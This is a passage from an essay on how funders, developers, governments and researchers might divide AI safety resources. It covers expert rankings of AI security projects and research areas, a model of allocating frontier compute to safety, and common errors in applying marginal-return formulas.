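| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
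| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for expert red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Importance and cost-effectiveness produced very different rankings. The resource hub came first for cost-effectiveness although its importance score was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's. By raw score, auditing protocols were the only project in both top tens. (The study's appendix also counts the risk management framework, which ranked eleventh for importance.)

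The importance scores depend heavily on how Gekker and colleagues converted participants' ratings. They turned the scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. If ten people all rate a project 4, it scores 10, but if three of them choose 5 instead, it scores 37. With such small panels, two or three ratings of 5 can move a project far up the list.

Counting efforts is also a crude way to measure a baseline, because a $50 million programme counts the same as a $500,000 one, and the researchers couldn't count work that companies and governments keep private. Gekker and colleagues recruited participants partly through professional networks, which may have narrowed the range of views.

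The paper also has a conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that helped design the method and sells red-teaming and auditing. Red-teaming specifications and auditing protocols both ranked in the top three for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the conflict, and the research organisation RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before they began. The conflict is a reason to check these two scores with another panel, but not to dismiss them.

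O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used a gentler scale in a larger survey, *Expert Survey*, which invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas. The 53 who took part rated each area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25.

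Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, followed by tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. But only three people rated the importance of forecasting, and all gave it 5. A fourth rating of 3 would have tied it with the fifth-place area. The top 15 scores ranged only from 17 to 21.25, whereas the security study's importance scores for the projects above differed by a factor of more than five. Some of that contrast comes from the scales rather than the experts' beliefs.

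Neither exercise can supply the three weights in the worked case, though both can help with choosing projects within a category. The security study covers only one part of the field, and O'Brien and colleagues left out governance, which makes up much of near-term strategy. Their tractability question also puts redesign at a disadvantage, since few new ways of building AI would show results after two years and $10 million, and theoretical areas did tend to rank near the bottom.

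An allocator could compare categories by asking reviewers how much good doubling the total funding of each kind of work would do. If returns are logarithmic, the ratios between a reviewer's answers are the ratios between the weights. The reviewers should answer separately before discussing their reasons, and someone should then recalculate the split with each reviewer's weights. If eleven of twelve versions give strategy the first unit, the funder can approve that grant while the argument about the rest continues.

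### What different allocators can do

Outsiders mostly can't change a *frontier developer*'s models, so the baseline for its own repairs, which is what others spend on fixing those models, may be close to zero even if the whole field spends 70 units on mitigation. Suppose that baseline is 2, the repairs have a weight of 0.1, and the figures for strategy and redesign are the same as before. The best split of 20 units is then 5.4 for the developer's own repairs, 12.3 for strategy and 2.3 for redesign. The developer may also owe its users repairs that the formula's allocation wouldn't cover.

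A developer can enlarge its safety budget as well as divide it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. His model starts with 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Taking computing power from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will eventually free up.

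In Gan's baseline case, customers are the cheaper source if they could use all of that released computing power at once. If they couldn't, some computing power should also come from capability research. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, it becomes the cheaper source, however much customers could use later. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

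He also finds that the developer should spend more of the safety budget early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. In his scenario, doing this with computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Promises about computing power are hard to check, because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research. For example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence.

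A *government* can require developers to pay for audits worth 10 units, which raises that baseline without a grant and leaves its own money for other work. It can also do work that no private funder could, such as the deterrence strategy ranked first for importance in the security study. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of two to five years and more than $10 million to secure AI infrastructure, a scale that suits governments.

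A ministry with plenty of funds but only six people who understand the technology should calculate the split in staff time rather than money. A small country also has reason to choose a different split from the field as a whole, because it can benefit from redesign research done abroad but may be the only one able to repair its own welfare software.

A *foundation* can pay for work that no company profits from and no voter asks for, and can keep evaluators financially independent of developers. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applies the same rule to causes instead of kinds of safety work, trying to equalise marginal returns across its global health and wellbeing portfolio.

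If other funders share a foundation's goals, have good judgement and have already put their money where it does most good, the weights are probably 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, in proportion to the baselines of 70, 10 and 20. The next unit is worth 0.01 in each area, so the small size of the strategy budget is no reason to add to it. A foundation that wants to correct the split needs to explain why the others' split is wrong. For example, the other funders may be legally barred from funding lobbying, or may need results within a year.

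An *individual researcher* usually has to choose one kind of work. One person barely changes the totals, so the first-unit values from the worked case are enough for the comparison: 0.0057 for mitigation, 0.030 for strategy and 0.015 for redesign. Redesign is the better choice for someone who would be more than twice as productive there as in strategy. Mitigation is better than strategy only for someone who would be more than five times as productive there. Differences this large are plausible, for example between a mathematician's work on proofs and on draft legislation. A researcher can also start a project before any funder knows it is possible.

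### What should change the split

An allocator should decide in advance which observations would change the split, because bad news about a favourite programme is easy to explain away afterwards. Each row of the next table makes one change to the original worked case.

| Observation | Change to the inputs | Mitigation | Strategy | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder gives strategy 15 units | Strategy's baseline rises to 25 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
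| Officials keep ignoring the advice that grantees send them | Strategy's weight falls to 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| A new design works in a large model | Redesign's weight rises to 0.6 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Companies cut their safety teams | Mitigation's baseline falls to 30 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Repairs start to last twice as long | Mitigation's weight rises to 0.8 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Better repairs, even if they are important news, don't change the split in the last row, because mitigation would need a weight above 0.84 to receive anything.

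A serious incident is harder to interpret because it often changes both the weight and the baseline. After the break-in at Hugging Face, repairs looked more urgent, but OpenAI also moved staff and computing power to them. If mitigation's weight and baseline both rise by half, the next unit is worth the same as before. The funder should wait to see what others do, unless the victims need help that nobody else will provide.

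### Common errors

Some errors come from the formula itself. The forum discussion *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* points out that logarithmic returns make the first unit of a kind of work infinitely valuable if nobody has spent anything on it. As a result, any newly invented category goes to the top of the list. For example, a category with a weight of 0.01 and a baseline of 0.1 would beat strategy in the worked case by more than three to one. The allocator can correct this by including related work in the baseline, or by asking what the first grant would pay for.

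Other errors come from how people use the results.

| Error | Symptom | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the ideal split for the whole field | The funder's shares stay the same whatever others fund | Subtract the baselines before dividing the money |
| Counting neglect twice | The smallest category wins under almost any weights | Keep neglect out of the weights, since the baseline already includes it |
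| Using average returns | Proposals cite the field's greatest successes | Look at what the last few grants above the cut-off achieved |
| Ignoring other funders' reactions | A category's total hardly grows after a large grant | Ask them beforehand whether they would withdraw |
| Trusting small differences in scores | Removing one rater changes the ranking | Recalculate with a range of weights |
| Giving everyone a little | Several grantees are still looking for the rest of their minimum budget | Fund fewer projects fully, or share the cost with other funders |
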